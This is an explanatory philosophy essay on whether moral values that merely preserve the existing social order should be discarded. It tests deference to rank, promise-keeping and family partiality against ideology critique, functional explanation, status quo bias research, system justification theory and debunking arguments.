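# Should We Discard Values That Only Protect the Existing Order, and Can We Tell Which They Are?

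## What does it mean for a value to protect only the existing order?

Many moral values help hold a society together. People who expect each other to keep their word can trade and make plans, and people who respect an office tend to obey whoever holds it. Critics of morality have long suspected that some values do nothing more than this. Karl Marx and his followers argued that the prevailing ideas of a class society keep its workers compliant. In a related charge, Friedrich Nietzsche traced humility and compassion to the resentment of the powerless. Conservatives answer that valuable existing things can deserve protection even when something better could replace them. The dispute is about whether anyone can tell which values only protect the existing order, and whether people should give those values up. It belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what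 could make them true.

Three examples show the difficulty: deference to hereditary rank, promise-keeping, and partiality to one's family. Deference to hereditary rank is the habit of treating a duke as entitled by birth to obedience and admiration. Partiality to one's family leads parents to feed their own children before they give to strangers.

Admiration for the rich and powerful, promise-keeping and partiality to family all help keep a society stable. Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, held that the disposition to admire the rich and powerful is necessary to maintain the distinction of ranks and the order of society. In the same sentence he called it "the great and most universal cause of the corruption of our moral sentiments". Promise-keeping supports contracts, treaties and everyday appointments. Partiality to family gets children raised, and communities reinforce natural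 affection with social pressure. *Socially Enforced Nepotism* develops a model in which people who care about their reputation help relatives who can never return the help.

A moral commitment is system-preserving when its acceptance helps keep an existing social arrangement in place. All three values meet this definition, but few people would discard all three. Many would drop deference to dukes, but almost nobody would drop promise-keeping. If stabilising a society were itself a defect, we would have to discard all three. The complaint against a value must therefore be that it is *merely* system-preserving, and nearly all the difficulty is in working out what "merely" means here.

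Evidence of wide approval does not help much here. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues proposed that morality is a collection of solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation, and they tested the idea against ethnographic records of 60 societies. The predicted behaviours turned up in almost all of the records, and according to *Trust and Cooperation* the descriptions were uniformly positive. Their list of cooperative values includes respect (yielding to settle a conflict without a fight), family obligation and reciprocity, so each of the three examples closely resembles a value that people approve of nearly everywhere. The result is good evidence that such values are useful and widespread, but it gives no reason to keep two of the three and drop the other.

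### Origin, function, content and justification

Someone who complains that deference "only props up the aristocracy" might mean that deference came from the aristocracy, that it now benefits them, that it tells people to favour them, or that nothing justifies it. One of these claims can be true of a value without the others being true.

A value's present function may differ from its original one. People may have begun deferring to lords in exchange for protection, then continued for centuries after the lords stopped protecting anyone. In that case, the origin of deference would be a poor guide to what it does now.

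A value's content can also differ from its function. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), part of which Eagleton (1994) reprints in *Ideology*, the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished what a set of beliefs is about from how it influences action. Beliefs about the nature of the gods, for example, may in practice regulate trade and politics. Among the three examples, the content of deference openly favours the present arrangement, since people are expected to honour those who now hold rank. The content of promise-keeping is neutral, since two conspirators who plan to depose the duke rely on each other's word at least as much as his tenants do. Partiality to family also looks neutral, but it has a large effect on rank. A duke who leaves his title and land to his son is partly looking after his child. Even a society without deference could keep the same families in its upper class through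 ordinary parental devotion.

Whether a value is justified is a separate question from how it arose and what it does. A person could know everything about how the practice of promising arose and what it does for commerce, and still wonder whether to keep an inconvenient promise.

### Three ways to criticise an ideology

The critique of ideology is the oldest systematic attempt to say what is wrong with values that prop up a social order. In the critical sense, an ideology is a set of beliefs and values that helps sustain unjust or oppressive social relations. The word also has a neutral sense, in which every group has an ideology because its members share beliefs and attitudes. Buchanan and Levinson (2024) point out in *Theories of Ideology* that the remedy depends on which sense is used. Writers who use the critical sense tend to assume that a reasonably just society would do better without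 ideologies. The neutral sense leaves open the possibility that a large and diverse society cannot function without them, in which case the sensible aim is to limit the harm they do.

Geuss distinguished three grounds on which critics condemn an ideology: the false or confused beliefs it contains (epistemic criticism), the function it performs (functional criticism), and its origin (genetic criticism).

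Epistemic criticism looks for characteristic mistakes, such as taking a social arrangement for a fact of nature, or the interest of one group for the interest of all. Another is overlooking that people have made a belief true by acting on it, as when a ruling group thinks the people beneath it are incapable, denies them schooling, and then cites the results as evidence. Deference to rank is highly vulnerable to criticism on all these points if it rests on the idea that noble birth brings superior ability. Promise-keeping is hardly vulnerable, because it depends on so few contestable beliefs about the world. Partiality to family falls in between. A father who thinks his daughter matters more than other children from every point of view is mistaken. If he thinks only that he owes her more than he owes them, an error of fact is much harder to find.

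Functional criticism condemns a value for what it supports, usually domination. Geuss considered several definitions of domination, and each needs a moral premise before it gives a reason to reject a value. If domination means the power to frustrate other people's preferences, any workable society legitimately does some of that, so supporting it is no fault. If it means frustrating preferences under a claim to authority that people accept, there is nothing wrong with supporting it when the claim is valid. Adding that the power is unequal does not help unless unequal power is always illegitimate, and Marxists themselves hold that some inequality of power was historically necessary. Geuss finally considered domination beyond what the society needs to maintain itself, and asked why even that should always be illegitimate.

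Deference sustains an unequal distribution of power, and partiality to family sustains an unequal distribution of advantages. Promise-keeping can also be accused of protecting the existing order. On the Marxist account that Buchanan and Levinson summarise, workers are legally free to refuse any job offer but must eventually accept one, because capitalists control the means of production. Anyone who believes this should concede that a worker's sense of being bound by his contract helps to keep exploitation going, yet hardly anyone concludes that promises do not bind.

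Genetic criticism appeals to where a value came from, or to people's motives for holding it. Geuss was wary of it, since people can do the right thing for the wrong reasons. Someone may cultivate a virtuous habit out of vanity, discover the vanity, and sensibly keep the habit. He made one exception, for values that people would no longer see a reason to hold if they admitted their motives to themselves. A tenant who reveres the duke only out of fear might be an example, because once he admits the fear, he has no reason left to think the duke deserves reverence. But a mother who learns that natural selection favoured devoted parents can still see a reason to be devoted to her child. Debunking arguments are attempts to extend this exception much further, on the grounds that a belief loses its justification if what produced it was insensitive to the truth.

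### A working definition

A value is merely system-preserving, then, when three things are true of it:

- it persists because it stabilises the existing arrangement;
- that explanation does not run through the value's being correct, or through anyone's seeing what is right about it;
- no justification for it remains apart from the arrangement it protects.

The claim about persistence is a functional explanation, which explains why something lasts by its effects. Showing that the effects exist is not enough to establish it. Bowing to the duke may help to keep him in place, but perhaps tenants bow from habit and would do so even if it helped nobody. The explanation becomes credible when someone can show how the effect sustains the practice, for instance that the duke's steward renews the leases of those who bow. The social theorist Jon Elster, whose work appears in Eagleton's collection, thought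 that functional explanations must include such links. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had argued that a reliable pattern of consequences could support a functional explanation even if nobody knew the mechanism. Elster replied that such a pattern might be a mere correlation, and doubted that any historical case meets Cohen's own standard.

The clause about correctness is there because a value can stabilise a society and also be right. Promise-keeping probably lasts in large part because it lets people rely on one another, which is also a large part of what is good about it. People can see this, which is one reason the practice survives, so the value's merits are part of the explanation for its survival.

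For a value to pass, people's appreciation of the reasons for it must be part of the explanation of why it persists. This wording also avoids requiring a moral fact to cause the value's persistence. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) describes non-naturalist realists, philosophers who believe in moral facts but deny that such facts play any part in causal explanations. If the definition required a moral fact as a cause, then on their view no value could pass, and promise-keeping would be condemned along with deference.

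Both claims are largely but not wholly empirical. Historians, anthropologists and psychologists can gather evidence for them, but an investigator needs some idea of a value's merits to say that it persists for reasons unconnected with them. Moral assumptions enter even earlier, in the choice of what to study. *Questioning origins* points out that theorists who explain how morality evolved from emotion each have to decide which emotions are moral, and that this decision contains ethical assumptions.

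Whether any independent justification remains is a moral judgement. It can help to imagine the arrangement gone. Two survivors of a collapsed state who have promised to share their food must still share it. Parents still owe their children special care after a revolution. Once the dukedoms are gone, however, deference to dukes has no point unless its defenders can name something else it was good for, such as gratitude for service or an orderly succession. Whether those reasons are good enough is also a moral question, which data about tenants can't answer.

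A value with no independent justification may still be justified by the order it protects, if that order is good. Respect for court verdicts, for example, would have no point without courts, yet few people think it worthless. Showing that a value only protects the existing order is therefore not enough to show that people should discard it, because that also depends on whether the order is good.

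### What it would be to track the good

A value that merely preserves the system contrasts with one that is responsive to what is good, or, as philosophers often put it, *tracks* the good. What tracking involves depends on what moral truth is.

A moral realist believes some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or values. On this view, tracking is something like accurate measurement, because people's values respond to a truth that would exist anyway. If everyone in a kingdom, including the tenants, sincerely approved of hereditary rank and continued to after long reflection, the realist could still say they were all wrong.

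A constructivist thinks that moral truths depend on what follows from the standpoint of those who value. The contrast with realism owes much to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. *Constructivism in Metaethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) describes her view that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, whereas realists, as she portrays them, think the correct procedures exist because there are independent moral truths to track. For a constructivist, a value tracks the good if it would survive the right kind of reflection. This leaves plenty of room for error because, as Street notes, a person can have a reason without believing that she has it. Her reasons depend on what she would judge after putting her values in order.

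Constructivists disagree about how far this reaches. If the truth depends only on each person's own values, a kingdom of people who are content to defer and whose values are consistent may have made no mistake. Korsgaard sets a stricter test. She argues that valuing anything commits a person to valuing humanity in everyone, and that roles such as parent or friend create special obligations only when a person can endorse them on those terms. A parent's loyalty can pass this test, but a Mafioso's cannot, however sincere he is. A duke who thinks that his birth makes other people his inferiors would probably struggle to pass it too.

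Realists and constructivists nonetheless often use the same method of moral inquiry. They begin with considered judgements, which are moral judgements that people hold with confidence after reflection, in conditions that do not favour error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, John Rawls, who gave the idea its standard form, wanted the person judging to be reasonably well informed, to be neither frightened nor upset, and to have nothing to gain or lose by the answer. The last requirement is hard to meet in judging deference, because the duke and the tenant who would like to stop paying him both have a stake in the answer.

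People then adjust their particular judgements and general principles until the two fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. Plato gives an example of one such adjustment. Someone who believes that justice means returning what one has borrowed considers a friend who lent him a weapon and has since gone mad. He sees that he should not return the weapon, and revises the principle. Realists can treat the result of this process as evidence of a truth independent of it. Lenman (2015), in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, prefers to see the process as a search for standards by which people could agree to live together.

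Lenman also holds that a judgement should survive knowledge of its own causes. Humans care intensely about their children largely because they are mammals who have few offspring and nurture them, and his own concern for children easily survives knowing this. But if he felt uneasy that a friend often cycles to work, and then learned that a hypnotist had trained him to feel disgust at the word "often", he would withdraw the judgement. Partiality to family passes this test, at least in outline, and promise-keeping surely does too. Deference to rank is less straightforward. A tenant who learns that his reverence has lasted because it was convenient for landlords will probably trust it less. Whether he should give it up depends on what else he believes about merit, gratitude, order and equality, and he may have learned some of those beliefs from the same landlords.

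## How do moral commitments come to favour the arrangements people already live under?

A tenant who reveres his duke learned to, as did everyone he grew up with, and their reverence benefits the duke. Social theorists have mostly explained why such values benefit the powerful by pointing to power itself, since people at the top can shape what everyone else believes. Psychologists have mostly pointed to a liking for whatever already exists, which would benefit the duke even if he did nothing to encourage it.

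### Ruling ideas and how they might rule

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels gave the best-known explanation based on power. "The ideas of the ruling class are, in every epoch, the ruling ideas," they wrote in *The German Ideology*, a line that Michael Rosen quotes and then criticises in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*. They argued that the class that controls material production also controls the means of mental production, such as presses and schools, so people without those means mostly get their ideas from people who have them. Some members of the ruling class, in their account, make their living as thinkers by perfecting the class's illusions about itself. A class that is still trying to take power has to present its own interest as everybody's. Marx and Engels thought there was some truth in this at first, because a rising class does share interests with other groups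 outside power. They associated honour and loyalty with the rule of the aristocracy, and freedom and equality with the rule of the bourgeoisie.

Marx never developed a theory of ideology, but Baumann (2025), in *Marx and the missing theory of ideology*, finds the beginnings of three separate accounts in his writings. One treats ideology as part of the superstructure (the law, politics and culture that rest on an economic system), one as the ruling ideas of the rulers, and one as false consciousness.

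Later Marxists made a stronger claim. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, describes the standard version, on which ideology exists because it benefits the ruling class, and works by making domination look legitimate, natural, or both. This is a functional explanation, since it explains why ideology exists by the benefit it brings. The theory also treats ideology as false consciousness. Values are not true or false in the way that factual beliefs are, so Rosen counts a value as false consciousness when holding it goes against the holder's interests.

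Elster's demand for a mechanism applies directly to the Marxist claim. He found no account of how an ideology's effects would in turn produce or sustain it, though he did not deny that an ideology can have the effects Marxists attribute to it.

Natural selection lets biologists explain a trait by its benefits. Giraffes with longer necks reached more leaves and left more offspring, so the usefulness of long necks helps to explain why giraffes have them. Elster thought societies had no equivalent, apart from special cases such as competition between firms, where profitable habits can spread because firms without them go bankrupt.

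He also complained that functions are too easy to find, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (2004), a set of annotated seminar notes. A Marxist can say that a government serves a capitalist's profits when it helps him, protects the capitalist class from its greedier members when it restrains him, and protects capitalism's reputation when it acts against the whole class. The same reasoning can't explain why tenants revere a duke or why they make fun of him in the tavern, because it fits both. Reverence would keep them quiet, and jokes would let off steam.

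In *Réplica a "marxismo funcionalismo y teoría de juegos" de Elster*, G. A. Cohen (1986) agrees with Elster that traditional Marxism uses consequences to explain causes, a conclusion each had reached independently. But Cohen distinguishes knowing *why* something exists from knowing *how* its usefulness produced it. Someone could correctly say that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them feed, without being able to say how the benefit led to the necks. He is therefore willing to accept a reliable pattern across parallel cases in place of a mechanism.

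Such a pattern would be very hard to establish for values. A historian would need to compare many societies in which deference would have stabilised social ranks with many in which it would not have. Cohen himself conceded that Marxists had not yet produced good accounts of how their functional explanations work.

Rosen asks whether a society is more like an animal or a species. An owl maintains itself, so we can explain what it eats by what it needs without saying much more. A species does not maintain itself, and claims about what giraffes need are shorthand for a long story about individual giraffes breeding and dying. If a society is like an owl, the Marxist needs no further story, but he does need evidence that societies generally produce the beliefs that would preserve them. If it is like a species, he needs a story about individuals to match Darwin's. Rosen finds neither the evidence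 nor the story. He also notices an odd asymmetry in Marx, whose rulers form ideas that suit their own interests while everyone else passively takes in ideas that suit the rulers. We still need to explain why a tenant believes in aristocracy, though it is easy to see why a duke does.

### Learning as the missing feedback

The most promising answer to Elster is that people learn by reinforcement, keeping the habits that have worked out well for them. Van Parijs (1986) proposes this mechanism in *El marxismo funcionalista rehabilitado*, accepting that a functional explanation needs one. Reinforcement can work much faster than natural selection because it changes the habits of the same individual rather than eliminating individuals with the less useful trait. Somebody must at some point notice, if only dimly, the connection between the habit and its result, but most people need not be aware of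 it most of the time.

Van Parijs describes a version in which people change their ways only when they are dissatisfied enough. They then try things more or less blindly until they reach a condition they can tolerate, and they stay there even if something better was available. Mathematicians would describe this as an absorbing Markov process, in which the chance of leaving is close to zero from some states and close to one from others. On this account, the arrangements that last are only good enough to stop people looking further. Marxists who want to explain a whole economic system this way have to give up the idea that history leads to the best one.

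Another problem is that a society can rarely try out a new form of property, whereas speakers of a language try out small changes all the time, thousands of them across a population. If a society changes its form of property often, it has no stable arrangement to explain, and if it does so rarely, it learns very little from the changes. Van Parijs thinks the threshold version can survive this problem, because even a few trials will eventually move a society out of a condition that people find intolerable. The problem seems much less serious for deference than for capitalism, because each tenant can find out for himself what happens when he doesn't bow.

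A value can also be common because societies acquire it more easily than they lose it. Van Parijs compares this kind of stability to an irregular stone on a beach with one broad flat side. Waves tip it off its other sides more easily than off the flat one, so it usually lies flat, and nobody would say it does so for the sake of some benefit. The same could happen among societies. Suppose a deferential country has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing its deference, and a country without deference has a 1 in 4 chance of acquiring it. In the long run, the country will be deferential about 96 per cent of the time (0.25 divided by 0.26). A traveller who found deference almost everywhere might conclude that it was there because it served the dukes, but the figure would be the same if it served nobody.

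### Do people comply because they approve?

All of this assumes that people in unjust societies hold values that support those societies. Rosen doubts that we need to assume this. He says Marxists tend to reason that capitalist societies are oppressive and their members accept them anyway, so the members must suffer from false consciousness, and the society itself must have produced it. Even if the society is oppressive, the last two steps do not follow.

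His alternative is a group of hostages held by a lone gunman. Each hostage knows that together they could overpower him, but also that whoever moves first and alone will be shot. So they sit still, and we cannot infer from this whether they think the gunman has a right to hold them. The philosopher Joseph Heath makes a similar point about revolutions, which Buchanan and Levinson discuss. Revolutions are dangerous and tiring, and even a worker who would gain from one may prefer to let others do the work. If his joining raises the chance of success by one in ten thousand, then on self-interest alone he should join only if he would gain more than ten thousand times as much from success as he would lose by joining.

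A tenant who bows only because the steward is watching doesn't value deference, so there is no such value for us to discard. This is a serious challenge to anyone who infers people's values from their obedience.

In *On Mountains and Molehills*, Finlayson (2014) replies to Rosen at length, partly on the logic of free riding. Rosen's argument supposes that each person does better by hanging back from an uprising, whatever the others do. Finlayson compares this with the prisoners' dilemma, a standard puzzle about two partners in crime who must separately decide whether to inform on each other. In the philosopher David Lewis's version, which she uses, informing earns a prisoner an extra $1,000 whatever his partner does, but each gets $1,000,000 if both keep quiet and only $1,000 if both inform. She argues that if both prisoners are perfectly rational, are in the same position and know it, they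 will choose alike, so they should compare only the outcomes in which they do the same thing, and keep quiet. By the same reasoning, perfectly rational subjects would rise up together. Many decision theorists would reject limiting the comparison to those outcomes, because one prisoner's silence does not cause the other's.

Her other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that showing why perfectly rational people might not rebel does not explain why actual people don't. Actual people have poor information about who else is unhappy, what caused their troubles and what would happen if they resisted, and some have moral scruples. She also thinks Rosen is asking the wrong question, because the theory of ideology was never mainly meant to explain why the oppressed do not rebel.

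Buchanan and Levinson add that people face a problem of collective action only once they have thought of acting. Someone who believes that dukes are part of the natural order never gets as far as Heath's calculation about whether to rebel. Ideologies can also motivate resistance. Allen Buchanan, in *The Explanatory Power of Ideology*, wants a concept broad enough to include revolutionary ideologies. A person who thinks he has a duty to resist may join an uprising even when staying out would better serve his own interests.

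Obedience can come from fear, isolation, a failure of imagination or real approval, and in most villages it probably comes from all four. One way to tell them apart is to watch what happens when the risk of disobeying disappears. Tenants who bowed only because they could not coordinate should stop soon after they learn that everybody else is ready to stop, while those who really approve will carry on for a while and may be angry with the tenants who stop.

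### How people come to mean it

In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, sketches how a tenant who bows out of prudence might come to think that he ought to bow. The sketch is a series of short numbered remarks and cites no experiments, but it explains the change at the level of individuals, as Elster wanted.

People first learn to anticipate when an action will anger somebody, and since that person has friends, they have to anticipate the friends' anger too. Within a group, people then settle on norms, openly or tacitly, and the powerful and prestigious have more say in what those norms are. The norms also require people to punish violators, for example by gossip or exclusion. In our village, the duke therefore does not have to watch every tenant. A tenant who fails to bow has to worry about his neighbours, who may get into trouble themselves if they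 are seen drinking with him.

Some norms discourage people from discussing other norms. A group may shame anybody who questions an existing rule or mentions that it has a downside, which protects the rule regardless of its merits. Bostrom concludes that a group can be stuck with norms that harm it, although he adds that many alternatives that look better would in fact be worse. Shaming critics also makes the absence of criticism unreliable as evidence that people are content with a rule. If nobody in the village ever criticises deference, that could be because nobody has a complaint or because complaining is dangerous.

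Buchanan and Levinson's discussion of "moral pioneers" fits this picture. These are the first people to attack an arrangement that most of their society finds unobjectionable, as the first British abolitionists did. They tend to be people who can withstand exclusion because they can find other company and business, who have enough influence to get a hearing, and for whom being moral is an important part of who they are. If people kept silent only because they were content, we would have no particular reason to expect the first critics to be those best able to bear the consequences of speaking.

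When following a rule reliably predicts a later reward, people can also come to value the rule for itself, a change Bostrom calls "intrinsification". As long as the steward favours tenants who bow, they bow and teach their children to bow. The children learn that bowing is decent behaviour before they know what a lease is. When the steward dies and his successor renews everyone's lease, many of them go on bowing and feel ashamed if they forget. This would explain how deference can survive the loss of the benefit that started it. It would also supply both halves of the loop that Elster asked for, since the reward sustains the practice at first and the neighbours' disapproval does so afterwards.

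The values people end up with need not favour the powerful. Bostrom describes "norm invasion", in which a few people adopt a norm and extend it by blaming those who break it, and the norm may eventually stop suiting those with the most power. Groups also adopt norms without foreseeing where they lead. "Help anyone in need" is a convenient rule in a small band of hunters, but it becomes very demanding when they meet large numbers of needy strangers. Norms that protect the weak might have come from people with altruistic inclinations, or from an elite faction that promised the populace something in return for help against another faction. Nietzsche credited the powerless themselves with inventing the morality of humility and compassion.

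Intrinsification also happens whether or not a value is good. Children presumably learn to keep promises much as they learn to bow: they are rewarded and scolded at first, and later develop a conscience about it. We should expect the best values, as well as the worst, to have begun as means to a reward and to be sincerely held now.

### Preferring what is already there

The mechanisms described so far depend on someone rewarding or shaming people. Several lines of experiment suggest that people tend to favour existing arrangements even when nobody pressures them to.

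William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students questionnaires about hypothetical choices. In one, the student has inherited money and must choose among four investments. Some students saw the four options with none presented as the existing investment. Others read that most of the money was already in one of them, and that the costs of moving it were insignificant. Across the scenarios, people tended to choose an option more often when it was already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser saw the same tendency in university employees' real choices of health plans and retirement schemes. New employees took up newly available health plans more readily than their longer-serving colleagues did.

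This result has replicated fairly well. Xiao, Lam, Piara and Feldman (2021), in *Revisiting Status Quo Bias*, repeated four of the scenarios in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 American participants. They found strong support for the bias in the three scenarios about budgets, investments and jobs, but no substantial support in the fourth, about the colour of a car.

Sticking with an option isn't always a bias, though. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pointed out that changing can be costly and that the alternatives may be less familiar. They also listed psychological causes, such as the greater weight people give to losses and their wish to avoid regret. Status quo bias here means an *unjustified* preference for the present state of affairs, so an experimenter has to rule out good reasons for the preference before claiming to have found the bias. The investment question does this quite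 well by making the costs of moving trivial, but this is harder to do for a constitution. Philosophers have devised the reversal test, which checks whether people who oppose a change in one direction would welcome a change in the other.

Choosing the existing option is also different from thinking it good. Eidelman, Crandall and Pattershall (2009) studied the second in *The Existence Bias*. They proposed that people treat the mere fact that something exists as evidence that it is good. In one study, participants compared two sets of university degree requirements and rated a set more favourably if told it was the one in force. In another, participants found the shape of a pictured galaxy more attractive when told that more galaxies looked like that.

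The students who preferred the existing degree requirements may have had a good reason. The university has presumably tried those requirements without provoking serious protest, and if a rule's existence is some evidence that it works, giving it some credit is sensible. The experiment can't easily distinguish sensible credit from excessive credit. The preference for common galaxies is harder to explain this way, because galaxies aren't selected for their appearance. But that preference is mild, and much weaker than reverence for a hereditary ruler.

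In *Inequality, Discrimination, and the Power of the Status Quo*, Kay, Gaucher, Peach and colleagues (2009) tested whether people are motivated to see the way things are as the way they should be, which they called "injunctification". In four experiments, they strengthened people's motive to defend their social system, then asked about the existing distribution of political power, the way the government spent public funds, or the small share of women in politics or business. Participants with the strengthened motive were more inclined to think that the existing arrangement was the desirable one. In the business study, they also thought worse of people who went against the pattern.

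Because the researchers varied the motive, the results suggest more than a habit of giving credit to whatever has lasted: reminding people how much they depend on a political system does not improve its track record. Still, the effects are shifts in answers measured minutes after a prompt, and social psychology experiments from that period have a mixed replication record. It would be unwise to rest a theory of inequality on four such studies.

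The inference from "is" to "ought" also appears early in life. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017), in *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, introduced children aged 4 to 13, and a group of adults, to two invented groups called Hibbles and Glerks, which differed in harmless ways, such as which berries they ate. Participants then judged whether it was all right for a Hibble to eat the berries that Glerks usually eat. Children tended to disapprove, especially the younger ones, whether the two groups were competing or cooperating. A further study traced the disapproval to what the group usually did, and ruled out the explanation that children dislike it when an individual breaks with his own past behaviour.

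The Hibbles have no ruling class that gains from conformity about berries, and the children had no stake in the matter. So at least some of the pressure in favour of existing practices arises without a ruling class, though a ruling class could certainly take advantage of it. If older children and adults mostly grow out of condemning Hibbles for harmless nonconformity, then a tenant's lifelong reverence for the duke needs some further explanation, such as pressure from neighbours.

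### Do people at the bottom defend the system most?

John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji brought the psychology and the Marxist question together in *The Role of Stereotyping in System-Justification and the Production of False Consciousness* (1994). Other psychologists had said that people want to think well of themselves and of their own group. Jost and Banaji argued that people also want to think well of the social system they live in. The duke can satisfy all three wishes at once, but the tenant's wishes conflict, because thinking well of the system may mean accepting that he belongs near the bottom of it.

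Buchanan and Levinson describe a fuller version of the theory, in which political elites develop and spread ideologies, and other people adopt, mostly without noticing, the ones that best meet their psychological needs. These needs include the wish to see the system as fair, as well as needs related to uncertainty, risk and the fear of death. Other needs sometimes outweigh the wish to see the system as fair, so the theory allows for people who become critics of the system.

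Buchanan and Levinson are not satisfied with this, and ask why a desire to *see* one's society as just should be more basic than a desire to live in a just one. If injustice makes people anxious, they might decide that it is not really injustice, but they might equally try to put it right. The theory does not explain why the first response should be the usual one.

System justification theory predicts that people who feel the most conflict between their own interests and their faith in the system will defend it hardest, because defending it is how they resolve the conflict. Jost, Pelham, Sheldon and Sullivan (2003), in *Social Inequality and the Reduction of Ideological Dissonance on Behalf of the System*, looked for this pattern in five American national surveys and reported several cases. Poorer respondents were more likely than richer ones to say that large differences in pay are necessary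 to get people to work hard. Poorer Latinos were more likely than richer Latinos to trust government officials.

The prediction that people of lower status see their social system as more legitimate did badly in a larger test. Mark Brandt (2013), in *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?*, used two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 respondents in all. Averaged across the years of the American surveys and across countries, the relationship was most often practically zero or ran in the opposite direction, with people of higher status more favourable. Taking differences in inequality and civil liberties into account gave the hypothesis little more support. Brandt, Kuppens, Spears and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in new data in *Subjective Status and Perceived Legitimacy across Countries*. Among 12,788 people in 30 countries, those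 who placed themselves higher on the social ladder tended to think the system more legitimate. None of the eight conditions the researchers tested reversed the relationship.

The failure of this prediction does not refute the whole theory. Jost and his colleagues had called it the strongest form of their hypothesis, and poor people could often defend the system without defending it more than the rich do. The surveys undermine the claim that the poor are its strongest defenders, since the rich seem to defend it more, as common sense would suggest.

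Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears (2018) think that a special motive to justify the system is unnecessary. *Addressing Evidential and Theoretical Inconsistencies in System-Justification Theory with a Social Identity Model of System Attitudes* explains disadvantaged people's support for the system by their attachment to groups. They may support a national system because they identify with the nation. They may hope that their own group will rise within the system, and believing that the rules are fair encourages that hope. Or they may just be accurately reporting that their group has low status and that this is unlikely to change soon.

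What the tenant has reason to reconsider depends on which explanation is right. If he needs to believe that the system is fair whatever it is like, we can learn little about the system from his approval. But he may support it because he expects his children to prosper, which is a prediction he can check. The survey results fit the second sort of explanation better, though they don't rule out a general motive that is stronger in some people than in others.

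Social dominance theory, another account that Buchanan and Levinson discuss, begins with differences in how much individuals like hierarchies between groups. Those who like them more tend to support institutions that distribute goods unequally. According to the theory, some ideologies act as "legitimising myths" that persuade people to accept such institutions, while others reduce hierarchy. Its proponents acknowledge that it explains little about where a particular ideology gets its content or how it spreads. A preference for hierarchy also differs from a preference for the existing order, since in a society of equals anyone who wanted hierarchy would have to oppose the existing order.

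### From a biased judgement to a mistaken value

Even if all the biases in these experiments are real and strong, they are biases towards whatever exists, and that includes promise-keeping. In *The Existence Bias* and the Samuelson and Zeckhauser studies, the researchers could detect the bias because they chose which option to describe as existing and could swap the labels for different participants. This method doesn't depend on which set of degree requirements is better, so we cannot use it to find out. A participant who favoured the existing requirements because of the label may well have favoured the better ones.

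A bias towards the familiar weakens approval as evidence that a value is good. Suppose people approve of 90 per cent of the good values they grew up with but only 20 per cent of the bad ones. If we start out thinking a value is as likely to be good as bad, learning that people approve of it should raise our confidence that it is good to about 82 per cent. If the bias leads people to approve of 70 per cent of the bad values as well, their approval should raise our confidence only to about 56 per cent. Approval is then very weak evidence for the value, but it would be evidence against the value only if people approved of bad existing values more often than good ones, and none of these experiments suggests that they do.

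The figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. To measure them, a researcher would need a list of values already sorted into good and bad, and the experiments were supposed to help with that sorting. Even without real figures, a tenant who learns about the bias has a reason to give less weight to the fact that deference has always seemed right to him. Whether deference is right depends on other things, such as what the duke does with the rents.

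## Does the origin or function of a value count against it?

Suppose a historian tells the tenant that his village reveres dukes because, two centuries ago, a steward evicted every family that didn't. The tenant may feel that this counts against his reverence. The duke's lawyer could answer that this is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from.

In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan traces the term to a logic book that Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen published in 1934. Around the same time, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach insisted that how someone arrives at a theory is a separate question from whether it is well supported. Reichenbach had lost his post in Berlin under the Nazis, and Srinivasan thinks he wanted to answer their condemnation of theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

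Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, discusses a case in which Reichenbach's rule is clearly right. Somebody has suggested that Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if this is true, a critic would still have to find flaws in Marx's reasons to refute him. But origins sometimes do matter. If a person decides what to believe by flipping a coin, her belief is unjustified, because how a coin lands has no connection with the truth.

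### The debunking argument

Kahane sets out the general form of a debunking argument, which in slightly simplified wording is:

1. *Causal premise:* a certain cause explains why a person holds a belief.
2. *Tracking premise:* that cause does not track the truth about the matter.
3. *Conclusion:* the person is not justified in holding the belief.

The causal premise is hard to satisfy. Every belief has some causes unconnected with its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this is no objection to the theory of relativity. For the argument to work, the cause must explain the belief so fully that nothing that tracks the truth could have contributed. It must also explain why the person still holds the belief. Marx's skin condition might have led him to the subject of alienation, but good arguments might be why he kept his views on it.

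Applied to deference, the argument runs:

1. Tenants believe they owe the duke reverence because stewards rewarded it and neighbours shamed anyone who withheld it.
2. Rewards and shame would have produced this belief whether or not dukes deserve reverence.
3. So tenants are not justified in believing that they owe the duke reverence.

This looks fairly strong, at least against a tenant who has never thought about the matter. But an almost identical argument applies to promise-keeping:

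1. People believe they ought to keep promises because communities reward reliable partners and shun unreliable ones.
2. Communities would have done this whether or not promises bind.
3. So people are not justified in believing that they ought to keep promises.

The causal premise is about as plausible for promise-keeping as it was for deference, so any difference between the two cases must lie in the tracking premise. The pressure punishes unreliability, so it tracks the truth if promises bind largely because people rely on them, but it might not if they bind for a reason unrelated to reliance. We therefore need some idea of what makes promises binding before we can tell whether the argument against them succeeds.

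A royalist can use the same defence, saying that dukes deserve reverence because rank keeps the peace, and that stewards reward reverence because they can see that rank does this. To answer him, we would have to argue that rank does not keep the peace, or that keeping the peace is not a good enough reason for reverence, and the history of the evictions won't settle either point.

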